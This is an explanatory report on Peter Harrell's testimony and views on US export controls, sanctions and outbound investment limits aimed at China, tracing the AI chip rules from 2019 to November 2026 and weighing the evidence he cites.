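# Peter Harrell on US Export Controls, Sanctions and AI Chips

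## Who is Peter Harrell, and what are the controls he testifies about?

Peter E. Harrell is an American lawyer and former government official who works on economic sanctions, export controls and trade. He was senior director for international economics at the White House from January 2021 through 2022, under President Joe Biden. Since then he has testified at least three times on how the United States should limit the flow of money and technology to China, twice to committees of the House of Representatives and once to a commission that advises Congress. Much of that testimony concerns export controls, which forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. The most contested controls cover advanced computer chips, including those companies use to train and run AI models, and the machines that make such chips.

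The Treasury Department runs financial sanctions, the Commerce Department writes most export controls, and a committee drawn from several agencies reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Arguments about China tend to involve all three. Peter Harrell dealt with each kind of policy in government, and as a lawyer he now advises companies that must follow the rules. This experience helps explain why congressional committees call him to testify.

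### Career

Harrell graduated from Princeton in 2002 and from Yale Law School in 2008. Early in his career he reported for Congressional Quarterly and worked on Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, according to *Peter Harrell*, a biography from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Washington think tank where he was later a nonresident scholar. He served on the State Department's Policy Planning Staff from 2009 to 2012 and helped develop Secretary of State Hillary Clinton's agenda for "economic statecraft", the use of economic tools in foreign policy.

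From 2012 to 2014 he was the department's deputy assistant secretary for counter threat finance and sanctions. He helped develop US and international sanctions against Iran, Russia and Syria in that job, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Visiting Fellow Peter Harrell*, which dates from his fellowship there (2017 to 2019). He was in private practice from 2015 to early 2021, advising companies on sanctions compliance. He was also an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. He joined Biden's transition team in September 2020.

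His White House post was a joint appointment to the National Security Council and the National Economic Council, the two staffs that coordinate security policy and economic policy for the president. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Peter Harrell*, a short official biography from 2024, gives his main duties:

- He co-led the work on supply chains under Executive Order 14017.
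- He led negotiations with the European Union on the Data Privacy Framework, an agreement on moving personal data across the Atlantic.
- He represented the White House on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks.
- He worked on sanctions and export controls against Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.
- He worked on strategies for digital policy, 5G and telecommunications.

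Harrell's biographies differ on how senior some of these roles were. The Commission and Carnegie biographies say he worked on the Russia measures, while *Peter Harrell*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, describes him as leading the policy processes that imposed them. Harrell himself gave the more modest account of his work on foreign investment, telling a House committee in *Combatting the Economic Threat from China* (Harrell, 2023) that he had taken part in CFIUS as a non-voting observer.

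He was still at the White House on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department issued its first broad chip controls on China. The Carnegie, Commission and ITIF biographies mention no role in designing those controls. They do connect him with the Russia controls, which he draws on heavily when he talks about China. His overlap with the chip rules matters a little for how to read him, because when he told the Commission in 2024 that those rules had "the hallmarks of a successful export control strategy", he was judging the work of an administration in which he had served.

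Harrell is now a visiting scholar at Georgetown University's Institute of International Economic Law. According to Georgetown Law, he researches US trade law and the global trading order. He also hosts the podcast *Security Economics*. Carnegie lists him as a former scholar, so ITIF's biography is out of date in describing him as a current Carnegie fellow.

He also practises law, advising companies and investors on sanctions, trade compliance and other international risks. This work could influence his views in either direction, because lawyers in this field get more work when the rules multiply, while their clients often want fewer rules. Neither Carnegie nor ITIF names his clients. In his 2024 statement he said that his views were his own and that he spoke for no organisation.

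### How export controls and sanctions work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues most US export controls. In the *Statement of Alan F. Estevez* (2022), Estevez, then head of the bureau, gave its purpose as advancing "national security, foreign policy, and economic objectives". Its main legal authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets BIS regulate exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, according to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). American rules can therefore still apply to a chip after its first sale. For example, a distributor in Singapore may need a US licence to resell a controlled chip to a buyer in China.

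A licence is permission for a particular transaction. The exporter applies, and BIS decides under its published review policy for that type of case. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS normally refuses, so the licence requirement works much like a ban, whereas an applicant has a real chance under "case-by-case review". A government can therefore loosen a control a great deal by changing the review policy without repealing the control, as BIS did for some AI chips in January 2026.

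An entity-based control depends on who the buyer is. The best-known example is the Entity List, on which the Commerce Department names foreign companies and other parties that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply them. A country-wide control depends on the product and the destination, so anyone who wants to send a certain class of chip to China needs a licence, whoever the buyer is. Entity-based controls are narrower, but they make diversion easier. Diversion is the movement of controlled goods to a forbidden user or country, often through middlemen. Either kind of control has the most effect when it covers a chokepoint, a product or tool that the target country needs and cannot readily make or buy elsewhere.

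The controls also depend on what counts as an export. Shipping a server to Shanghai is an export, but until last month, renting out time on the same server in a third country was not, for most purposes. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network fell outside its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could often lawfully use one in a data centre abroad.

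Sanctions, as the term is used here, target people and money more than goods. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers financial sanctions. In their strictest form, these bar Americans from dealing with a named person, company or bank. Because so much world trade runs through dollars and American banks, losing access to them is damaging. In 2023, Harrell told the House Financial Services Committee that the dollar's position gives the United States "financial sanctions that have teeth".

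Secondary sanctions reach further, penalising firms or banks in third countries that deal with a sanctioned target. In December 2023, for example, Biden authorised the Treasury to sanction foreign banks that facilitate sales to Russia of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The banks can be sanctioned even if no American is party to the sale. Harrell came to export controls by way of sanctions, so it is perhaps unsurprising that he has proposed something similar to back up the chip controls on China.

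The remaining controls cover investment. CFIUS reviews foreign investment in the United States, while an outbound investment rule limits US investment in certain foreign technology companies. When Harrell testified in February 2023, he complained that no tool clearly let the government review an American company's investment in a Chinese chip firm, even though new export controls were keeping high-end chips and tools from China. That August, Biden declared a national emergency over the efforts of "countries of concern" to advance technologies for military purposes, the legal step that made such a rule possible.

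### The chip controls since 2019

The controls first targeted individual companies, then expanded to all of China, and have since been both tightened and loosened. In *Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field*, Harrell (2024) gave a short history of the first five years that broadly matches the first three entries here.

- **2019:** The first Trump administration restricted exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. It and the Biden administration later added other firms to the lists, among them the chipmaker SMIC.
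- **7 October 2022:** BIS imposed country-wide controls on exports to China of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. It also added more Chinese companies to the Entity List, as WITA's *U.S. Export Controls Against China* (2024) summarises.
- **October 2023:** BIS kept the China-wide licence requirement and extended the rules to more products and countries, with the stated aim of closing loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.
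- **January and May 2025:** In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips with different tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
- **September and November 2025:** BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed ones (the Affiliates Rule), then suspended the change within weeks as part of a trade deal with China, as International Trade Insights (2025) reported. The suspension now runs through 10 January 2027.
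- **January 2026:** BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and similar AI chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.
- **June 2026:** The Commerce Department applied export controls to some advanced AI models, a separate matter from chips, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).
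- **November 2026:** BIS began to require licences for advanced chips bound for data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China.

The January 2026 change followed President Trump's announcement on 8 December 2025 that the United States would let approved customers in China buy the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) lists what an applicant must show: that the sale will not reduce the chip production available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer has compliance procedures that include screening its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. An earlier deal raised different objections because the government let chip sales to China go ahead in return for a share of the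 revenue.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the November rule, which took effect on 19 November. It applies when the exporter knows that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, will provide computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China or to foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, though many shipments to US-headquartered companies there are exempt. Finally, it formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

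So in one year BIS made it easier to ship some powerful chips to China and harder for Chinese companies to rent them outside China. Morrison Foerster's lawyers still see a clear long-term trend towards tighter control since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". That seems fair for the period as a whole, but the H200 decision was a large step the other way, and the Affiliates Rule has been suspended for nearly all of its existence.

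### His testimony

Official records show three appearances since Harrell left the White House.

- **7 February 2023, House Financial Services Committee.** The hearing, in the committee's own record *Combatting the Economic Threat from China* (2023), ranged widely. Harrell spoke about industrial policy, the dollar, data security, tariffs and foreign investment, and asked for a narrow system to review US investment in Chinese technology.
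- **17 January 2024, House Foreign Affairs Committee.** The subject was US investment in China, as the title of the record makes plain: *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money into China's Military Might* (2024). Matthew Pottinger of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, testified with him.
- **23 May 2024, U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.** Harrell sat on a panel about limiting the flow of key technologies to China. His written statement, dated 16 May, is his fullest treatment of export controls in these three appearances, and it also covers Chinese technology and data risks inside the United States.

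The last of these bodies, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, studies the U.S. relationship with China and makes recommendations to Congress. It is not a Senate committee, though it met in a Senate office building, according to the transcript of its *Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024). Harrell had not testified to it before.

Harrell had probably testified to Congress before 2023. Carnegie's biography refers to "multiple congressional committees" and calls the February 2023 hearing the most recent, without naming the others.

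There is no record of Harrell testifying before the Senate Banking Committee, which questioned Estevez in 2022 about the work of BIS. The witnesses at its hearing on sanctions and export controls on 28 February 2023, *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions* (2023), were Daleep Singh, Clay Lowery and Kevin Wolf. (Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, later appeared on the same Commission panel as Harrell.) Harrell was also not among the four witnesses at the committee's AI hearing on 11 June 2026, *AI and the American Dream* (2026).

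The May 2024 statement is the latest testimony on record, and it predates every change to the chip rules from 2025 onwards. The controls Harrell praised to the Commission were the rules of October 2022 and October 2023. When he testified, BIS would normally have refused a licence to send an H200 to China.

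## Why does he prefer rules for whole countries and sectors to lists of companies?

Harrell's main reason is that an entity-based control works only if officials know which companies to name, and he doubts that they can know this in China. In January 2024 he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that identifying every problem company in advance was "virtually impossible". He blamed the size of China's economy and "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of enlisting civilian companies and universities in the country's military build-up. A country-wide control on exports, or a sectoral rule on investment, also covers companies that officials have never heard of.

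### The argument against lists

His example of a company that officials noticed too late is SenseTime, a Chinese surveillance technology firm. Americans were investing in it as early as 2017. He said the US government didn't understand its role in surveillance in Xinjiang, the region where China has persecuted the Uyghurs, and impose export controls on it until 2019. A list didn't help in those two years because nobody in government had a reason to put SenseTime on it. A sectoral rule could have applied from the first investment, but only if officials had already thought to include facial recognition.

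Restrictions on a named company can also be evaded, as the case of Huawei suggests. After the first Trump administration restricted exports to Huawei, Harrell told the committee, China set up front companies to obtain the technology that Huawei no longer could. Matthew Pottinger, who was Trump's deputy national security adviser, said at the same hearing that the restrictions had slowed Huawei and bought time, but that it had eventually found a way round them through newly established companies. The Affiliates Rule, now suspended, would deal with part of this problem by covering companies that listed firms own, but it would do less about front companies with hidden owners.

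A Chinese firm that is allowed to buy a chip can also pass it to another Chinese firm that is not, and American officials have little chance of seeing the transfer. In his May 2024 statement to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Harrell gave this as a reason to expect more country-wide controls in other technologies. A list might fail even if every company obeyed it because, in Harrell's view, military-civil fusion lets the government give a restricted firm's work to others in the same industry.

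I find this argument (to put it in the terms of the trade) strongest for goods already inside China.

 A country-wide control removes the need to police transfers between Chinese firms, but smugglers can still bring goods in through third countries.

Kevin Wolf, who ran the Entity List process for seven years at the Commerce Department, has a different complaint about lists. He told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that no other country controls exports to named end users in this way, which makes the list "an inherently unilateral tool". A foreign supplier can often take an order that an American one must refuse. Wolf would still keep such controls, and he wants allies to pass laws that would let them impose their own, because controls on products don't always work either.

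Giovanna Cinelli, a fellow at George Mason University's National Security Institute, was more concerned that companies cannot easily tell what conduct will put a firm on the Entity List. She also compared 19 government lists and found that the same company often appeared on ten or eleven of them, so she proposed merging the overlapping entries. Harrell agreed that the lists overlapped and wanted a central search tool, but he thought the separate lists reflected real decisions to treat companies differently. Wolf had spent his years in office trying to create a single list of controlled products and a single agency to run it. Cinelli opposed the single agency because she feared groupthink.

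### Where he would keep lists

Harrell still wants lists for calling out companies that do particular harm, and for restricting exports to Chinese companies in third countries, such as those in Southeast Asia. A control on shipments to China doesn't cover shipments to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia. The October 2023 chip rules already covered some of these exports without a list, by requiring licences for buyers outside China whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there.

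He would also make some lists stricter. He told the Commission that the government should presume that Americans may not invest in a company on the Entity List. He urged the Biden administration to make more use of a separate list, begun under Trump in 2020, that bars Americans from buying the publicly traded securities of companies linked to China's military. Pottinger said it included only 68 companies.

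Harrell is more cautious about the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, which carries its strictest financial sanctions. The Defense Department lists all of China's major mobile operators as linked to the military. He pointed out that if the Treasury put them on the SDN list, American companies in China could not use the telephone. Sanctions on Huawei would cause trouble for European operators such as Deutsche Telekom that still use its equipment in their networks.

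Even so, he told the Commission that the US should move towards SDN sanctions on Huawei, with licences for those foreign operators, because the existing limits had slowed it for only a couple of years. He uses Huawei to show the weakness of lists, yet part of his remedy is to put it on a harsher one. But officials know who Huawei is, and he objects mainly to relying on lists to catch companies they don't know about.

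Representative Andy Barr defended lists at the January hearing. He got Pottinger to agree that a ban on American investment would not stop Chinese subsidies, sales revenue or investment from other countries, whereas full sanctions would have effects well beyond the United States. Thomas Feddo, a consultant, also favoured Treasury sanctions at another House hearing, according to a summary by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. Barr seems right that sanctions hit a known company harder than an investment ban does. But they would not have helped with SenseTime in 2017, and they depend on the Treasury's willingness to use them. The committee's chairman, Michael McCaul, complained that the Treasury had declined to sanction the surveillance company Hikvision.

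### Money and know-how

Harrell explained the case for an outbound investment rule with a hypothetical. Since October 2022, American companies have been unable to send China the tools and designs for high-end chips, so Chinese firms are trying to develop their own. An American venture capitalist who may not ship a tool to China could still invest $20 million in a Chinese start-up building the same tool, then help it recruit staff and make contacts. Export controls cover the technology, but as Harrell understood the law, they were poorly suited to stopping investments that transferred no technology.

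Harrell had been asking for such a rule since his February 2023 statement to the House Financial Services Committee. He said then that the government lacked even a detailed picture of what Americans were investing in. He wanted it to require disclosure in narrow categories and to block the few transactions that posed serious risks. He advised Congress to start small and expand, as the United States had done with reviews of inbound investment in the 1980s. By 2024 he was defending outright bans in parts of some sectors, a firmer but still narrow position.

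Biden's Executive Order 14105, of 9 August 2023, provided for banning some investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum computing and AI, and for requiring investors to notify the government of others. Harrell praised the order, which he had worked on before leaving the White House. He also supported H.R. 6349, a House bill that would prohibit certain activities in covered sectors or require notification of them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The bill added hypersonics and high-performance computing, applied to Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, and would have given the policy a permanent basis in law. Harrell liked the notification requirement because investors would have to tell the government about start-ups it might otherwise miss.

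Representative Brad Sherman doubted that American money mattered. He said China's trade surplus with the United States was about a third of a trillion dollars a year, so if a start-up was a good investment, "the Chinese have $20 million". He was more worried about the advice and contacts that come with American investment, and wanted to stop those. Harrell addressed this point later, telling Representative Cory Mills that an American venture capital firm also helps a company reach the market, introduces it to customers and teaches it how to run the business.

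This is a good answer for venture capital, but it does little to justify limits on passive shareholdings, where the investor brings no advice. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, who testified on the Commission's next panel, rejected the premise, saying that "money always matters" and that any rule should include portfolio investment because most of the money had gone there. The size of the harm is hard to judge from public evidence. Harrell said the administration had catalogued many investments that later caused harm, but he knew of no public total.

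Pottinger agreed with Harrell about sectors but wanted to go much further. He suggested adding biotechnology, space, robotics, advanced manufacturing and some green energy. He also wanted to cover shares in listed companies and investments already made, and he preferred bans to reviews. Harrell replied, in effect, that the government had never done this before, so agencies and companies would need time to learn. A much broader law might also force the Treasury to restart its rulemaking, and Congress could add sectors later. Testimony published by the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2024), likewise recommended that Congress adopt targeted and proportionate controls.

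Harrell pointed to South Korea and Taiwan as evidence that such rules need not be expensive. Both restrict their chipmakers' investments in China and still have some of the world's most successful chip companies. But he acknowledged that their rules cover only the most advanced technology and that he wanted something broader, so the comparison is weak evidence of what his own proposal would cost.

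A sectoral rule also needs a definition of the sector. Cinelli said that only semiconductors, among the order's three fields, had classifications mature enough to guide investors, and that vague terms for AI and quantum technology would invite legal challenges. Harrell had already called the problem of definition one of the most complicated he faced in working on the order. His solution was to cover advanced general models and harmful uses such as surveillance, and leave out tools like a hotel's customer service chatbot.

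H.R. 6349 never became law. In December 2024, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2024) still described rival proposals, including sectoral bans, case-by-case review and sanctions on named companies. The Treasury's rules under Biden's order took effect on 2 January 2025. In December 2025, Congress put limits on outbound investment into law through the annual defence act. The limits cover the order's three fields plus hypersonics and high-performance computing. This sectoral approach is close to what Harrell had recommended, though the act also authorises sanctions on certain companies.

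### Widening controls and bringing in allies

Harrell takes the same gradual approach to export controls. He told the Commission that widening controls in rounds was "a strength, not a weakness", because officials can find gaps as they go and are less likely to cause serious unintended damage. Critics might instead see the October 2023 expansion of the chip rules as a sign that the 2022 version had failed. Another drawback of working in rounds is that Chinese buyers know after each one that another may follow. Harrell wants controls to take effect soon after they are announced, to limit stockpiling.

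He is also willing for the United States to act before its allies, as long as it is actively negotiating with them and has a plausible plan for bringing them along. He argued that some governments will not move until they see that Washington has. Japan and the Netherlands adopted broadly similar controls on chipmaking equipment after the US did. In May 2024, however, allies still had not stopped their citizens from servicing machines already in China.

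Wolf was much more worried about such gaps. He said a rule is ineffective by definition if it stops an American from doing a job and a foreign competitor takes over. He thought many allies lacked the legal powers to match American controls even if they wanted to. He proposed a senior envoy to work on the problem full-time. Harrell endorsed the idea and added that the US should also make its case to the public in Europe. Cinelli agreed that allies needed a better understanding of the threat and suggested sharing more intelligence with them, though she thought American powers of persuasion were "not so great" at the time.

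The number of countries needed to control a technology depends on the technology. In 2023, Harrell said that effective controls on high-end chips required only the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and that inviting more governments would risk adding "spoilers". Wolf similarly noted that quantum technology would involve Finland. A small group suits chips because few places make the critical equipment, but this approach will be harder to repeat in industries with more suppliers.

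### How small is the "small yard"?

Harrell says he generally agrees with Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, that the US should build a high fence around a small yard, meaning strict controls on a few technologies. He also wants the government to search for chokepoints across all 18 fields on the White House's list of critical and emerging technologies, which runs from AI and semiconductors to robotics and advanced materials. He considers even that too narrow and would add older industries that support China's military, above all aerospace, which still depends heavily on Western parts and expertise. When a commissioner asked where to start, he also mentioned navigation equipment for shipbuilding.

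He proposed searching these fields for chokepoints, not banning everything in them, though they don't sound like a small yard. Where the search found none, there would be little reason for a control. He also conceded that acting alone on aerospace would often hurt American companies while doing little to slow China. He hoped that European anger over China's support for Russia's arms industry would make joint controls possible.

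But other parts of his argument favor broader controls. He told the Commission that the US should aim to slow China's military progress as much as possible and should reconsider how it weighs commercial interests against security. If military-civil fusion makes it hard to separate civilian companies from military ones, it also makes it hard to say which industries should be left uncontrolled. He did not say which of the 18 fields he would leave uncontrolled. His proposal fits the slogan only if officials apply the chokepoint test strictly and are prepared to produce a short list.

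### Chinese technology and data in the United States

Harrell makes a similar argument about data flowing to China, where he thinks Washington has dealt with one product at a time, first TikTok, then drones, port cranes, security cameras and connected cars. In 2024 he described four ways Beijing could get Americans' data: buying it, collecting it through apps, taking it through hidden flaws in hardware or software, and hacking into the systems that store it. He wanted a policy that addressed all four, including stronger cybersecurity standards, limits on transfers of sensitive data, continued screening of Chinese acquisitions and a systematic review of risky Chinese technology already in use. He would start with a national privacy law, because China would have less to buy or steal if American companies collected less personal data.

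## How would he enforce the controls, and what does he say they cost?

Harrell gave his fullest account of enforcement in *Testimony of Peter E. Harrell* (2024), his May statement to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Much of it draws on how Huawei and Russia got around earlier controls. He wants new controls to take effect with less warning, and he wants sanctions on foreigners who sell China what Americans may not. He also asks for better checks by companies, tracking devices on sensitive machines and more money for BIS. He accepts that this would cost American companies something, but warns against giving those costs too much weight.

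### Less warning

Buyers who know that a control is coming can stock up. Huawei did so before the US tightened its controls in 2020, and Harrell cited a Nikkei Asia report that it had built a two-year reserve of its most important American chips. In 2023, Chinese chipmakers bought chipmaking machines faster in the months before Japanese and Dutch controls took effect. Harrell therefore wants as little time as possible between the first signal of a control and the day it applies. He doesn't think stockpiling permanently defeats a control, because companies eventually use up what they bought.

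Advance warning is harder to avoid than a formal delay between announcing controls and putting them into effect. Controls that need allies' cooperation take long negotiations, and news of those gets out. A government that threatens controls as a deterrent also has to do so publicly. The US and its allies made such threats against Russia in late 2021, and Russian imports of militarily useful goods jumped in the last three months of that year. Harrell cites the Russia controls as an example of quick implementation. They had little formal delay, but the threats had already warned Russia.

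There is also some tension with his argument in *Competition Policy 2025*, an interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk before the November 2024 election. He said the US can reduce its economic risks from China without major disruption if companies have time to adapt. He was talking mostly about tariffs and supply chains, but a control that surprises Chinese buyers also gives their American suppliers little time to adapt.

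The Bureau of Industry and Security came close to following his advice with its November 2026 rule on foreign data centres, which took effect four days after it was announced, though existing data centres got longer to comply. The bureau did the opposite with the Affiliates Rule, extending its suspension and so giving the subsidiaries of listed companies more than a year to buy.

### Sanctions on foreign sellers and banks

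Harrell also wants an executive order or an act of Congress authorising secondary sanctions to back up the chip controls. The sanctions could target companies that are based in countries outside the US-led controls and sell China high-end chips or chipmaking equipment, as well as institutions that facilitate the sales. His model is Executive Order 14114, Biden's December 2023 order on foreign banks that help Russia buy dual-use goods. Access to dollars is worth far more to most banks than the fees from one importer, so a bank that risks losing that access has a strong reason to refuse the payment, even if the seller is beyond the reach of American law.

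His evidence that the Russian version worked is weak. Chinese exports to Russia fell modestly in early 2024 after rising for most of 2023, and Harrell said many were continuing.

The model may also be harder to apply to China. With Russia, the US threatened banks in third countries to isolate a much smaller economy. With China, many of the banks handling the payments would be Chinese, and cutting a large one off from the dollar would do a lot of damage outside China. Harrell didn't say how he would deal with that. The idea looks more usable against middlemen in places like Singapore. The Commerce Department used the Entity List against one suspected middleman there, the data-centre company Megaspeed, in November 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026).

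### What the Russian evidence shows

Harrell cited *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, a 2024 Kyiv School of Economics study by Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, as evidence that export controls can weaken a military industry. He told the Commission that in late 2023 Russia's imports of "battlefield goods" were still about 10 per cent below pre-war levels, and its imports of "critical components" about 29 per cent below.

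The numbers match the study, although they are averages for January to October 2023. Battlefield goods are 45 product categories, such as semiconductors and communications equipment, that the governments imposing the controls watch most closely. Critical components are a broader set that the researchers chose themselves, including car parts and bearings.

I would not lean on the 10 per cent figure, to judge by the study's own baseline.

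That baseline runs from January 2021 to February 2022, which includes the months when Russia was stocking up. Russia imported $1.59 billion of battlefield goods a month in the last quarter of 2021, against an average of $1.04 billion for the whole period. Without that quarter, the average drops to about $0.89 billion, slightly less than the $0.93 billion a month that Russia imported in 2023, so the figures no longer show a fall. Critical components would still be down by about 21 per cent. However, these are dollar values, so if middlemen were charging Russia more, it was getting fewer parts for its money.

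Better evidence that the controls had some effect comes from March to July 2022, when imports of both groups fell by more than 45 per cent. But imports of battlefield goods had returned to their earlier average by the end of that year.

Harrell also cited President Zelensky's remark in December 2023 that Ukrainian intelligence saw a "deceleration" in Russia's defence industry. He added that Putin would hardly have turned to Iran and North Korea for weapons if Russian factories were working as well as the military wanted. However, Bilousova and colleagues also report Ukrainian government estimates, which Harrell didn't mention, that Russian missile production rose from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 by the end of 2023. Russia may have needed Iranian drones because it was using up weapons so fast.

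He drew a second lesson from a study of 2,797 foreign components that Ukrainian experts recovered from Russian weapons. Western firms produced 95 per cent of them and Chinese firms about 4 per cent. This suggested to Harrell that stopping smuggling and improving compliance by Western firms could matter at least as much as cracking down on suppliers in third countries. The 95 per cent covers producers from all the places that imposed controls, including Japan and Taiwan. American companies account for 72 per cent.

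The brand on a part shows which company is responsible for the product. It does not show where a factory made it, who sold it to Russia or which route it took. Nor does it prove that anyone broke the law, since Russia may have bought the part before the invasion. Bilousova and colleagues looked at these stages separately for the battlefield goods that Russia imported in the first ten months of 2023:

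| Stage | Countries imposing controls | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Producer's headquarters | 43.9% | 41.0% |
| Place of manufacture | 20.9% | 63.1% |
| Final seller to Russia | 9.7% | 38.0% |
| Last place of shipment | 4.8% | 53.2% |

Hong Kong accounted for another 30.9 per cent of final sales and 22.7 per cent of shipments. Chinese producers also look far more important in the trade data than in the count of recovered parts. The two measures cover different things, because the trade data include civilian goods and the weapons may contain older parts.

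Harrell knew that the brand was an imperfect guide, and said that many of the parts had probably come from factories in third countries, including China, and then disappeared among middlemen. The figures suggest that Russia had trouble replacing Western designs, which gives the companies behind them some leverage, but they don't show whether Western compliance matters more than pressure on China and Hong Kong, where most of the final sales took place. Bilousova and colleagues want producers to use that leverage at the first sale to a distributor, because the goods are much harder to follow after that.

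### Company checks and tracking devices

Harrell wants a long-term effort to improve compliance with export controls, similar to the one that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 in banking. Over several years, the Treasury and the banks expanded checks on customers and built systems to spot, report and sometimes stop suspicious payments. For exports, he wants companies and the government to share more information.

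The comparison is limited because a bank sees its customer's payments month after month, while a chipmaker may lose track of a chip once a distributor has it. Companies also need a reason to look. Bilousova and colleagues say that the authorities must be willing and able to investigate and to impose meaningful fines. Harrell does not make this point in his written statement.

Unlike money, physical goods can carry a tracker attached by the manufacturer. Harrell suggested location tags with "kill switches" that could disable equipment if it turned up in the wrong place. He thought these could eventually make it harder for Russia to smuggle in aircraft parts and for China to obtain chipmaking machines covertly. But foreign customers may not want a machine that someone in another country can switch off. That could push them towards suppliers outside the United States, a cost of controls that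 Harrell himself worries about.

Congress is now considering location checks for AI chips that differ slightly from what he described. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify whether exported chips have been diverted. The methods could include inspections, company statements or signals from the chip itself. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who says she is no legal expert, sensibly objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, since a smuggler who knows the date can move the evidence.

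Accounts from the chip industry conflict on whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though he has nothing from them in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

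The bill is not yet law. Lawmakers want to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December 2026.

### Chinese companies outside China

On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance to stop Chinese companies from getting round the chip controls through other countries. It confirmed that exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips to companies abroad with a Chinese parent. That requirement dates from November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, but companies had become unsure of it after BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026)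 describes the guidance as closing that ambiguity. Harrell had argued for restricting exports to Chinese companies in third countries, though he expected to use lists to do it.

The November rule on rented computing power went further. Its threshold is a total of 12 million units of "total processing performance", a standard measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers a data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after it has received its chips.

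The rule depends on what exporters know, so in practice exporters and data centres will have to find out more about their customers and who owns them. This is close to the bank-style checks Harrell wanted. But his 2024 statement didn't discuss rented computing power, and tags on machines and sanctions on sellers would do little to stop a Chinese company from legally renting chips in Malaysia.

### Who would do the work?

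Harrell asked Congress for more money for BIS and other export control agencies, but didn't give a figure. He linked the request to his plan to look for chokepoints in many more technologies. Bilousova and colleagues found that enforcement agencies, even in the United States, were poorly equipped for controls as broad as those on Russia.

In the ChinaTalk interview he focused more on how the government makes decisions. He said that the president should settle the direction and scope of China policy without going through a list of 600 Chinese companies, and that departments then have to combine their powers. He gave the example of port cranes, where the Coast Guard made it harder for ports to buy Chinese ones while the administration found money to help a Japanese company build them in America. He also wanted the officials who write a strategy to stay and carry it out, and he wanted lawyers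 to look for legal ways to do things but refuse anything unlawful.

Nazak Nikakhtar, who led BIS for a time under Trump and joined Harrell in the interview, put more of the blame on the agencies' habits. She said officials had spent two decades believing their job was to promote exports. When the host mentioned a report that BIS had approved about $350 billion of exports to Huawei over five years, she said it was awkward to ask the Dutch and Japanese to restrict sales while approving these exports. Harrell agreed that loopholes make it harder to win over allies.

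The events of November 2026 suggest that money was not the main problem, since a larger staff would not have helped much if senior officials didn't want to act. According to Rhodium Group, reports emerged that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department had also put off adding Megaspeed to the Entity List for months, despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

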